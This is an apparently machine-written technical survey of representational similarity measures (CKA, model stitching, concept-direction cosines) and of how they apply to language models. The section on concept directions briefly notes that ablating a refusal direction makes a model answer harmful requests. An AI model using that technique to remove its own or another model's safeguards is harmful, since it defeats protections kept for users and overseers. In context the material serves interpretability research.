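Aₖ(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ

CKNNA = Aₖ(K, L) / √(Aₖ(K, K) × Aₖ(L, L))

The weight αᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbors of i in both representations, and 0 otherwise. Replacing every product K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ with 1 turns the sum back into a count of shared neighbors. When k is large enough to include every other input, CKNNA becomes CKA without the self-comparisons. In the rectangle example, CKNNA is 1 for k = 1 and 0.70 for k = 3.

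Huh and colleagues switched to a nearest-neighbor measure after CKA showed only a very weak trend toward similarity between models. They argue that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable, but a measure chosen because it shows a clearer trend provides weaker evidence for that trend than one chosen in advance. Most of the measures they tried were highly correlated with one another across their 78 vision models.

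### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. It joins the front of network A to the back of network B:

stitched(x) = B_back(S(A_front(x)))

Model stitching uses a small map S, usually affine, to connect a layer of network A to the later layers of network B, while both networks stay frozen. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by B's accuracy. Applying an invertible linear map to A's layer doesn't change the best possible score, because S can undo it. But accuracy falls if A's layer lacks a small component that B needs, even if that component contributes almost nothing to CKA.

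Huh and colleagues trace model stitching to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photos of places and kept good performance. They found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

S can be fitted by direct matching, which uses least squares to reproduce B's activations from A's, or by task training, which adjusts S to make the final predictions accurate. Csiszárik and colleagues used task training in the experiments described earlier. On the same 20-layer residual network, direct matching worked fairly well at some layers and failed badly at others. Least squares treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they change the predicted class. Despite the flaws they found in task training, Balogh and Jelasity still consider it useful for showing that two layers are not functionally similar,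 because a failure is informative when the method is so flexible.

One successful stitch does not show that two layers are equivalent. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) gives the example of a single layer's input and output. The layer itself maps the input perfectly to the output, but if it has discarded information, there may be no map back. The paper therefore recommends stitching in both directions and reporting the lower score.

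### Tests of sensitivity and specificity

To find out which measure works best, one needs representations whose real similarity is known in some respect. The layer-matching test is one example. Ding and colleagues proposed a more general test based on what the representations can do:

1. Collect representations that differ in known ways, such as layer depth or random seed.
2. Score each one on some behavior, such as the accuracy of a linear probe, and take the best as a reference.
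3. For every other representation, compute the difference in behavior from the reference, and the distance from the reference according to the measure.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two.

A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect behavior and specific enough to ignore those that don't. These are Spearman correlations for BERT models:

| What varies | Behavior | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
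|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy where a word-overlap shortcut fails | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

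CKA did best when layers varied and worst when components were missing. The second result agrees with the earlier deletion test on BERT's last layer, where CKA detected a change only after 97 percent of the components had been deleted. Procrustes detected one at about 85 percent, by which point the classifier's accuracy had dropped to 70 percent.

The fourth row is the most surprising. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. All three measures partly predicted that difference, even though the activations came only from ordinary sentences. None of the measures did well in the last two rows.

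Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes because its score was always close to that of the best measure. Its average over the six rows was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA, so its consistency is a stronger reason to prefer it than its higher average.

That consistency didn't hold up when Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests on residual networks and small vision Transformers, with three image datasets. They also included stitching with direct matching. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations over the six combinations:

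| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.63–0.90 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.78–0.95 | 0.42–0.91 |
| Procrustes | 0.72–0.86 | about 0–0.99 |
| Stitching, direct matching | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.98 |

Procrustes also did poorly at matching layers between networks, with 19 percent correct for residual networks and 18 percent for vision Transformers. Scale may be part of the reason, since Balogh and Jelasity define the distance for centered activations, whereas Ding and colleagues also rescale them to length 1. Stitching did best overall, but it had an advantage because it measures accuracy on the same kind of task as the probes used to define the right answer.

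### Agreement with behavior

Two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, therefore compared predictions image by image. They took 19 vision models, some of them untrained, and 20 datasets, including stylized images, silhouettes, faces and flowers. For each model they trained a linear classifier on its activations, then measured how similarly each pair of models classified the test images. Finally, they correlated these behavioral similarities with the scores from each representational measure:

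| Measure | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction of activations | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The low score for linear prediction matters for neuroscience, where researchers often use this method to compare models with brains. Bo and colleagues suggest that the method is too flexible, since a trained network can predict an untrained network's activations quite well.

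The untrained models probably account for some of these correlations. Trained and untrained networks behave very differently, so any measure that clearly separates them will correlate with behavior. Procrustes separated the two groups by an average of 3.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear prediction. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons loosely, was best at separating convolutional networks from Transformers, but this distinction hardly affected behavior. A ranking based on trained models alone would be more informative for typical research.

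*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) compares 27 representations with a common reference using RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes, and the three measures rank them similarly. But much of the agreement comes from the gap between trained models and controls. Without the controls, agreement on the remaining 16 representations falls markedly, and CKA changes the order of the trained models most. The paper argues that choices within each measure, such as the distance in RSA or the number of components kept for Procrustes, deserve as much attention as the choice between measures.

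### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether representational similarity falls as the difference between two models' accuracies, or between their individual outputs, grows. Three check whether models from the same training group score as more similar than models from different groups. The groups differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial shortcut revealed the label, or how much the training data was altered to add variety. The last test checks whether similarity decreases with the distance between layers.

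CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Measures based on neighbors did best on graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision. It divides the number of neighbors that two sets share by the number of distinct neighbors in the two sets combined. Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

Such rankings hide a lot of variation. The table shows two cases, BERT on movie reviews and an 18-layer residual network on 100 ImageNet classes. The group tests use the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation, and the others use rank correlations. Higher scores are better in all tests.

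| Test | BERT, CKA | BERT, Jaccard | ResNet, CKA | ResNet, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Layer distance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

For this residual network, CKA matched or beat Jaccard similarity on five of the six tests, although Jaccard was the best measure for vision overall. A researcher with a particular question should therefore look at the relevant test rather than the overall rank.

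CKA's first place for language also comes from a narrow set of tests. The models were BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to classify text. The benchmark used only their last hidden layer, except in the layer test. The group tests are valid only if models trained differently also represent their inputs differently. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the models behaved as intended, but acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns.

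### What should a good measure track?

These tests give conflicting results partly because researchers want different things from a measure. Bo and colleagues want it to track behavior, since people who compare a model with a brain usually hope to infer that the two serve a similar function. A measure that is high for networks that behave differently can't support that inference. But Bo and colleagues don't require the measure to match behavior perfectly, because large networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

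One could also define similarity directly by how much models differ in behavior. Ding and colleagues object that a handful of probes can miss differences that matter elsewhere, and their own results support this. Models that behaved alike on ordinary sentences diverged on difficult ones, and their representations partly predicted the divergence.

Harvey and colleagues compare representations by the information that a linear decoder can extract from them. Rotating or shifting the activations doesn't change the accuracy of a linear decoder with a penalty on large weights, and it doesn't change CKA either. In this framework, CKA measures how well the decoder outputs from two representations agree, averaged over random targets. The weakness is that these targets assign unrelated values to different inputs, even to two nearly identical photos, and few real tasks do this. Harvey and colleagues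 note that one can instead compare the decoder outputs for a single chosen target, which seems preferable whenever the researcher knows which task matters.

The third position is that geometry is worth describing for its own sake. Williams and colleagues map thousands of networks by the shape of their representations, which requires no particular task. The map can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for, but its distances are not guaranteed to relate to behavior. Harvey and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks solved a task with similar algorithms but different geometry, and other work in which the order of learning several tasks affected the geometry.

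Almudévar and Ortega offer a way to connect these positions. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if both contain the same information about the answer. If this holds for a detailed task, such as naming dog breeds, it also holds for any coarser version, such as telling dogs from cars. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, so representations that are functionally similar for it are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. Similarity for one of those other tasks doesn't imply similarity for reconstruction.

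Two networks can perform the same task equally well and still have low CKA, because they can retain different information that is irrelevant to the task. Suppose two networks both separate cats from trucks along a component with variance 1. Each also has a component with variance 4, which represents background color in one network and camera angle in the other. If color and angle are unrelated to each other and to the class, linear CKA is 1/(1 + 16), or about 0.06. Both networks can classify every image correctly because their classifiers do not use the larger component.

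Networks with highly similar representations but different behavior are just as easy to construct. Two networks with identical last hidden layers have a CKA of 1, but if one has the signs of its final weights reversed, it will predict the opposite class. The theorem from Almudévar and Ortega doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what an ideal classifier could extract rather than what the network's own classifier does. It also doesn't apply to a CKA of 0.99, where one representation could still lack a component that the task depends on. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a practical case from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. CKA remained constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

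Even networks that behave the same now may respond differently to further training. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA, SVCCA and CKA can't detect such differences in general, because they depend only on the activations. Two models can have an RSA score of 1 and still differ in their Fisher geometry, which describes how small changes to the weights affect a model's predictions.

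## Comparing single directions by cosine

CKA and related methods compare how two representations arrange a whole set of inputs. Researchers who study language models often ask a narrower question, such as whether a model represents happiness in text the same way as happiness in images. They take one vector for the concept from each representation and compute the cosine of the angle between the two, which can give a completely different result from CKA.

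### How to obtain a concept direction

A concept direction is a single vector in activation space that stands for a concept. The most common recipe needs two groups of inputs that differ in the concept. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe it for refusal. One runs harmful and harmless requests through a model, records the activations at one layer and token position, averages each group and subtracts:

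v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Researchers call this a difference of means. They usually compute it in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a Transformer adds its output.

The same vector can change what the model does. Let r be v rescaled to length 1, and x an activation vector. Steering adds a multiple of r to x, and ablation removes the part of x that lies along r:

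steering: x + αr

ablation: x − (r·x)r

Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones.

A concept direction can also come from the weights of a linear probe trained to tell the two groups apart. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares the difference of means with two such probes. One is logistic regression. The other, linear discriminant analysis, has a simple formula:

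w ∝ Σ⁻¹v

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups. Suppose the group means differ by (1, 1), and the two neurons are uncorrelated within each group, with variances of 1 and 9. The probe's weights are then proportional to (1, 1/9), because the second neuron is noisier. The cosine between the probe's weights and the difference of means is 0.78, even though both vectors represent the same concept in the same data. A comparison between two models or datasets should therefore use the same method to find the direction in each.

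### Both vectors need one coordinate system

Unlike CKA, the cosine is meaningful only if each entry stands for the same thing in both vectors. In the cat, dog and truck example, networks A and B differ only in the order of their two neurons, but the difference between the animals' mean and the truck is (4.5, −1.5) in A and (−1.5, 4.5) in B. The cosine between these two vectors is −0.6, while the linear CKA between the networks is 1.

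The raw cosine between concept directions from separately trained models is therefore meaningless, and if the models differ in width, it isn't even defined. One can fit a map between the models first:

1. Run a set of inputs through both models.
2. Fit a map from the first model's activations to the second's. This could be the best rotation, as in the Procrustes distance, or a more general linear map.
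3. Compute the concept direction in each model from different inputs.
4. Apply the map to the first direction, then take its cosine with the second.

The third step needs new inputs because a flexible map can overfit. If there are at least as many neurons as inputs, the two directions could match perfectly regardless of what the models had learned.

The choice of map also affects how to convert the vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that differences of means and probe weights transform differently. If a matrix A turns each activation vector h into Ah, it turns a difference of means v into Av. A probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A, for the probe to give the same output. The two rules are the same for a rotation. But if v and w are both (1, 1) and A triples only the second neuron's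 activation, v becomes (1, 3), w becomes (1, 1/3), and the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.6.

Two datasets run through the same layer of the same model share coordinates, but comparing directions from two different layers is harder. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, treat directions from different depths as comparable because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Yao and colleagues object that two spaces with the same number of dimensions aren't necessarily the same space, and that moving a direction between them requires an explicit map. A high cosine between layers is still informative, because the residual stream gives a reason to expect directions to persist. A low cosine is ambiguous, since a later layer may have rewritten the same information along another direction.

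Despite this requirement, the cosine has three advantages over CKA. It has a sign, whereas multiplying every activation in a model by −1 leaves CKA unchanged. It concerns a named concept. Researchers can also add each vector it compares to the activations to test whether the model uses that vector.

### Two opposite cases

Suppose there are eight inputs, one for each combination of three factors a, b and c, each +1 or −1. A model with two neurons represents each input as (a, 3b). The direction for a is the mean representation of the four inputs with a = +1 minus that of the other four, which is (2, 0).

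If we rotate the model's activation space by 90 degrees, the model stores (−3b, a). The direction for a becomes (0, 2), and its cosine with the original direction is 0. CKA between the original and rotated activations is 1, because rotation doesn't affect CKA.

For the opposite case, let model A store (a, 3b, 0) and model B store (a, 0, 3c). The direction for a is (2, 0, 0) in both, so the cosine is 1. To find linear CKA, let X and Y be the activation matrices of A and B. The three factors are uncorrelated over the eight inputs, so the only nonzero entry of YᵀX is the one that pairs a with a, which is 8. XᵀX has 8, 72 and 0 on its diagonal, so its norm is 8√82, and YᵀY has the same norm. Therefore

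linear CKA = 8² / (8√82 × 8√82) = 1/82 ≈ 0.01

Both models represent *a* identically, but it accounts for only a tenth of the variance in each. The rest comes from *b* in one model and *c* in the other.

| First model | Second model | Linear CKA | Cosine for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, 3b) | (−3b, a) | 1 | 0 |
| (a, 3b) | (−a, −3b) | 1 | −1 |
| (a, 3b, 0) | (a, 0, 3c) | 0.01 | 1 |
| (a, 3b, 0) | (0, a, 3c) | 0.01 | 0 |

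In the last row, model B has its first two neurons swapped. The cosine of 1 in the row above therefore depends on the two models sharing a coordinate system, while the CKA of 0.01 does not.

### Scores over inputs and directions over neurons

CKA can be confused with the test described here because it sometimes reduces to a squared cosine. When one principal component dominates both representations, as in the block structure of large vision networks, CKA is approximately ⟨u₁, v₁⟩². But u₁ and v₁ contain the inputs' positions along each component, so they have one entry per input, while a concept direction has one entry per neuron.

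These two cosines can take any combination of values. If one model stores (b, 0) and another stores (c, 0), both have their only component along the first neuron, so the cosine between the directions is 1. The inputs' positions along it are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. If the models store (b, 0) and (0, b), the directions have a cosine of 0 and CKA is 1. (The cosine that defines CKA in general is a third kind, between two Gram matrices.)

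One can also use scores over inputs to compare a named concept across separately trained models without fitting a map between them. One projects each model's activations on the same inputs onto that model's own concept direction, then correlates the two lists of scores. For the rotated model above, the correlation is 1.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, did something similar with human ratings as the common reference. They computed vectors for 171 emotions in two language models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, by averaging activations over short stories about each emotion and removing components that also appeared in neutral stories. They then correlated each emotion's position along the first principal component with human ratings of its valence, meaning how pleasant it is. The correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with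 0.81 in an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models thus order emotions by pleasantness, although nobody could have compared their valence vectors entry by entry.

### What counts as a high cosine

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√d. If the first axis points along one direction, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of a coordinate is 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

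A cosine of 0.14 is then about nine standard deviations above chance. The two vectors are still only weakly similar, because the squared cosine, the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, is about 2 percent.

The random baseline is also too low, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. The difference of means between two randomly assigned groups of inputs still lies mostly along the large principal components. Two such vectors have a typical cosine of about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio from the section on estimating CKA. With a participation ratio of 100, that is 0.1, about six times the value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Shuffling the group labels and recomputing both vectors many times gives this higher baseline directly.

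**A shared mean.** Without centering, a large component shared by all activations inflates their cosines, as in the toy network. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, measured this effect in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. Two random text activations had a cosine of 0.75, and a text and an image activation had a cosine of 0.65. Rescaling the activations to unit length and centering them lowered these values to 0.17 and −0.17. The negative value is partly a result of the centering, which subtracted the midpoint between the text and image means and so put the two groups on opposite sides of zero.

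A difference of means avoids this problem because the constant cancels. But subtracting the same neutral mean from the means of two unrelated concepts can still make them look similar, because both vectors then contain the neutral mean with a minus sign. If all three means are independent and equally far from the overall mean, the cosine between the vectors is about 0.5. Using separate neutral inputs for each concept doesn't help if the neutral inputs differ from both concepts in the same way, so a comparison with several unrelated concepts is the safer check.

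**Unstable estimates.** A direction computed from too few examples is mostly noise. Braun studied how many are enough in one layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets about behavior and personality. For most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs gave more than 0.95. These figures somewhat overstate the stability because the 500 pairs included the smaller sample. Even with pure noise, that overlap would produce a cosine of √(100/500), or 0.45, for 100 pairs.

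A split-half check avoids the overlap. One divides the examples into two random halves, computes a direction from each, and takes the cosine between them, which is 0 on average for noise. The result also limits how high any other cosine can be. If the two halves have a cosine of h, the full-sample vector has a reliability of 2h/(1 + h), and

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

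In Zeng and colleagues' study, split-half cosines were at least 0.91, except for some image vectors in two other models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, where they ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. If the split-half cosines were 0.45 for the image vector and 0.91 for the text vector, two vectors with the same true direction would still have a measured cosine of about 0.77. Noise therefore can't explain why the text and image vectors for emotion in Emu3.5 had a cosine of only 0.09.

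### The choice of inner product

Even within one model, the cosine between two directions depends on a choice of coordinates that the model's predictions don't determine. A language model chooses its next token using the dot product between a vector for the context and a vector for each possible token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how multiplying all the token vectors by any invertible matrix A, and all the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ, leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

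The cosines between token directions change even though the model predicts the same words. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold lowers the cosine to 0.10, and shrinking that coordinate tenfold instead raises the cosine to 0.995.

Park and colleagues, who formalized the idea of concepts as directions, responded by choosing an inner product, which they call causal, that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits it with uniting probing and steering in one geometry. With an inner product fixed, one can convert a probe's weights into a steering vector and back. However, a cosine of 0 between two independent concepts is then partly a result of the definition, so it is weak evidence that the model represents them separately.

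As in the dispute between CKA and CCA, the issue is whether a score should ignore every invertible linear map. Ordinary cosines describe the geometry that training produced, which may matter even if other geometries would give the same predictions. This defense is weaker inside an attention layer, where vectors called queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. Yao and colleagues show that one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, so the angles between query directions are not a property of the model's function. That change does not affect the residual stream.

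### From one direction to several

Some concepts need more than one dimension. Language models arrange the months and the days of the week in a circle, for example, which takes at least two. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They searched for a subspace of the residual stream that contained the starting month, then replaced only that part of the activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. Replacing an eight-dimensional subspace just before a key step in layer 18 changed the model's answer as expected more than 95 percent of the time.

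Principal angles extend the cosine test from single directions to subspaces like these:

1. For each subspace, find k vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other that span it. Put them in the columns of Q_A and Q_B.
2. Compute the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B.
3. Each singular value is the cosine of one principal angle. An angle of 0 means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90 degrees means that a direction in one is at right angles to the whole of the other.

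With k = 1, the result is the absolute value of the cosine. In the example with three factors, model A uses the plane of neurons 1 and 2, and model B uses the plane of neurons 1 and 3. The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees because the planes share only the direction for a. CCA uses the same calculation, but its vectors have one entry per input, so the models don't need common coordinates.

Chance matters here too. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines average k/d, so larger subspaces look more similar.

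*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) compares two dictionaries of 16,384 feature directions each, one for Gemma-2-9B's original activations and one for the changes that fine-tuning made to them. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each direction in the fine-tuning dictionary, the paper takes the highest cosine with any direction in the original model's dictionary. These maximums averaged about 0.071. The highest of 16,384 random cosines in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067, but the paper compares its result with the expected cosine between random vectors, which is roughly 0. The principal angles between 256-dimensional subspaces averaged 74 degrees, while random subspaces of that size would average about 77.

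So the two dictionaries are hardly more similar than random ones. This fits the paper's conclusion that they are only weakly aligned, but a new dictionary of random directions would have given nearly the same result. Better evidence that the new directions capture something real comes from text not used for training, where they reconstructed the changes with 46 to 86 percent less error than the old ones.

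### High CKA with an unstable direction

The rotation example shows that two layers can have a CKA of 1 but share no concept direction. Van der Ben and colleagues looked for this in real models using their emotion vectors. For every pair of layers within each model, they computed linear CKA, with the 171 emotions as inputs, and the cosine between the layers' valence directions.

In Gemma, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two of the 40 layers. But the correlation between the first component and human valence ratings fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17, and the cosines between neighboring layers' valence directions reached only about 0.55 in absolute value. With 171 inputs, ordinary CKA gives even unrelated layers a considerable score, but their participation ratios would have to be around 124 for that score to reach 0.73.

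The sudden drop in Gemma could occur without the model losing or moving its representation of valence. If the two largest components have similar variance, a small change can swap their order. Valence would then become the second component, while CKA would barely change.

In Apertus, layers 22 to 31 formed a group with similar geometry, and their first components correlated with valence at 0.59 to 0.72 on stories that Apertus had written. Still, no two layers' valence directions had a cosine above 0.49 in absolute value. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similar layers need not share a valence direction, but acknowledge that the directions may be noise. A split-half check within each layer would distinguish these explanations. If two halves of the stories gave nearly the same direction at layer 25, a low cosine with layer 26 would reflect a real change.

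### Does the cosine predict the effect?

Two steering vectors can have different effects despite a high cosine, or the same effect despite being orthogonal, contrary to what people who compare them usually hope. For example, if a later layer responds only to the sum of two neurons, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) to their activations has exactly the same effect, although the cosine between these vectors is 0.

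Wollschläger and colleagues found this with refusal. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for directions that raise the model's refusal rate when added and lower it when ablated. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … with all λᵢ ≥ 0

where the vectors bᵢ are at right angles to each other. Each bᵢ controls refusal, and so does any mixture of them.

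Wollschläger and colleagues also show that directions at right angles may not act independently. Suppose a later layer adds neuron 1's activation to neuron 2. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but ablating the first changes the activation along the second after that layer. They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence, under which intervening on either direction must not affect the other in later layers. They report several refusal directions that satisfy it.

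Zeng and colleagues tested the link between cosine and effect more directly. For each of eight concepts, they computed one steering vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of images. They then used each vector to steer both kinds of output, with another AI model judging whether the concept had become more visible. The recovery score divides a transferred vector's success by that of the vector made for that kind of output, so 1 means that it works equally well. These are the results for UniAR's middle layers:

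| Concept | Cosine, text and image vectors | Recovery, text vector on images | Recovery, image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color (blue/red) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion (sad/happy) | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth (far/near) | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Left/right | −0.02 | 0.07 | not meaningful |

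The emotion vectors point in similar directions even though the activations are far apart. The average activation for happy images was 53 times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad images.

The two vectors for depth are almost at right angles, but each works nearly as well as the other. Color has the highest cosine, yet its image vector recovers less than half of the effect on text. Across all three models, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38. For text vectors applied to images, it was 0.76 in UniAR but slightly negative in Emu3.5 and Liquid. Each single-model correlation uses seven concepts measured at three depths in the model, which is weaker evidence than 21 independent points.

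Nguyen, Cox and colleagues compared vectors across datasets instead. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and built steering vectors to make the models mention the hint in their reasoning. In the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, the vectors from two question sets, GPQA and MMLU, had a cosine of 0.78. A vector built from all three datasets had cosines of 0.91 and 0.72 with these two, but it shared examples with them. The vector from the third dataset, BBH, had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.17 with the others, though it still increased mentions of the hint on MMLU.

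The low values are hard to interpret because the BBH vector came from layer 3, the MMLU vector from layer 10 and the GPQA vector from layer 15. The layers between 3 and 10 can greatly change a vector added at layer 3. When the researchers built vectors for four types of hint at a common layer, the average cosine was 0.88 in both Gemma models and 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B. But these vectors came from prewritten answers based on templates, so similar wording may account for some of the agreement.

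Nguyen, Cox and colleagues also built vectors in four ways, two using differences of means and two using gradient descent to make suitable answers more likely. The cosines between the two families were at most 0.04 in absolute value. On MMLU, all four methods raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points in Gemma-3 12B. The researchers infer that similar behavior doesn't require a shared direction. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because they measured these cosines on GPQA, where the difference-of-means vector raised mentions by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. Braun's results also support this inference. Seven styles of prompt produced clearly different vectors for the same behavior, and the vectors steered about equally well overall.

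## CKA applied to language models

CKA compares two representations of the same list of inputs. An image classifier's layer produces one set of activations per image, but a language model's layer produces an activation vector for every token of a text. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as an input before they can compute a score, and their choice can greatly change the result.

### Last token, average or all tokens

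In most language models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, therefore used the last token of each prompt. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, averaged the activations over each sentence instead. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) takes a third approach and treats every token as a separate input. It does this at 11 places in each layer, so a 32-layer model has 352 activation matrices and 61,776 pairs to compare.

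A hundred texts of 50 tokens each give 100 inputs under the first two options and 5,000 under the third. The larger number lowers the chance baseline, but tokens from the same text are not independent, so a re-pairing test has to keep each text's tokens together.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two models have one neuron each and read four texts of two tokens each. The first token produces an activation of 10 in both models for every text. On the second token, model A's activations are (−1, 1, −1, 1) and model B's are (−1, −1, 1, 1), which are uncorrelated.

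| Inputs | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Last token of each text | 0 |
| Average over each text | 0 |
| All eight tokens | 0.96 |
| Average, after lengthening two of the texts | 0.93 |

With all tokens as inputs, the score mostly reflects the difference between first and second tokens, which is the same in both models. Averaging avoids this when the texts have the same length, because the first token then adds the same amount to every average and centering removes it. In the last row, the second and third texts each gain two middle tokens that produce 0, so the first token adds 5 to the average of a short text and 2.5 to that of a long one. Both models' averages therefore mainly reflect text length, and CKA rises to 0.93 although the models still have nothing else in common.

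Models with different tokenizers may split the same text differently, so a token in one model may have no counterpart in the other. Using one vector per text avoids this problem. Comparing all tokens requires aligning them first, for example by keeping only those that appear in both tokenizations.

Comparisons across languages usually use a set of translated sentences. In *From FusHa to Folk*, Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026) used 2,000 sentences that exist in Modern Standard Arabic and in the dialects of 25 cities, and averaged the representations over the tokens of each sentence. They compared a standard-Arabic model with a dialect model by giving both models dialect text, giving both standard Arabic text, or giving each its own variety. The first two comparisons isolate the difference between the models, while the third also includes the difference between the texts.

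### How text length affects an averaged cosine

Many studies skip CKA and take the cosine between two averaged activation vectors. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that this cosine rises with text length even if the texts have nothing in common. They model each token's activations as a vector μ that all tokens share plus random noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging preserves μ but shrinks the noise, so averages of longer texts lie closer to μ and to each other. For unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

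1 / (√(1 + ρ/m) × √(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²

In the simulation, d is 4,096, σ is 1 and μ has length 10, so ρ is about 41. Two unrelated texts of 100 tokens each then have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If one text is lengthened to 333 tokens, the similarity rises to 0.79.

Earlier work had reported that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar measured this with cosine similarity and linear CKA on 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined a language's "Python proximity" as its similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the remaining languages. They also computed a length ratio for each problem, dividing the number of tokens in the shortest solution by the number in the longest. In the middle layers of CodeLlama-7B, the three text properties they tested, of which length ratio was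 by far the most important, explained 72 percent of the variation in Python proximity with cosine similarity and 13 percent with linear CKA. The standardized coefficient for length ratio was +0.86 with cosine similarity and −0.37 with linear CKA.

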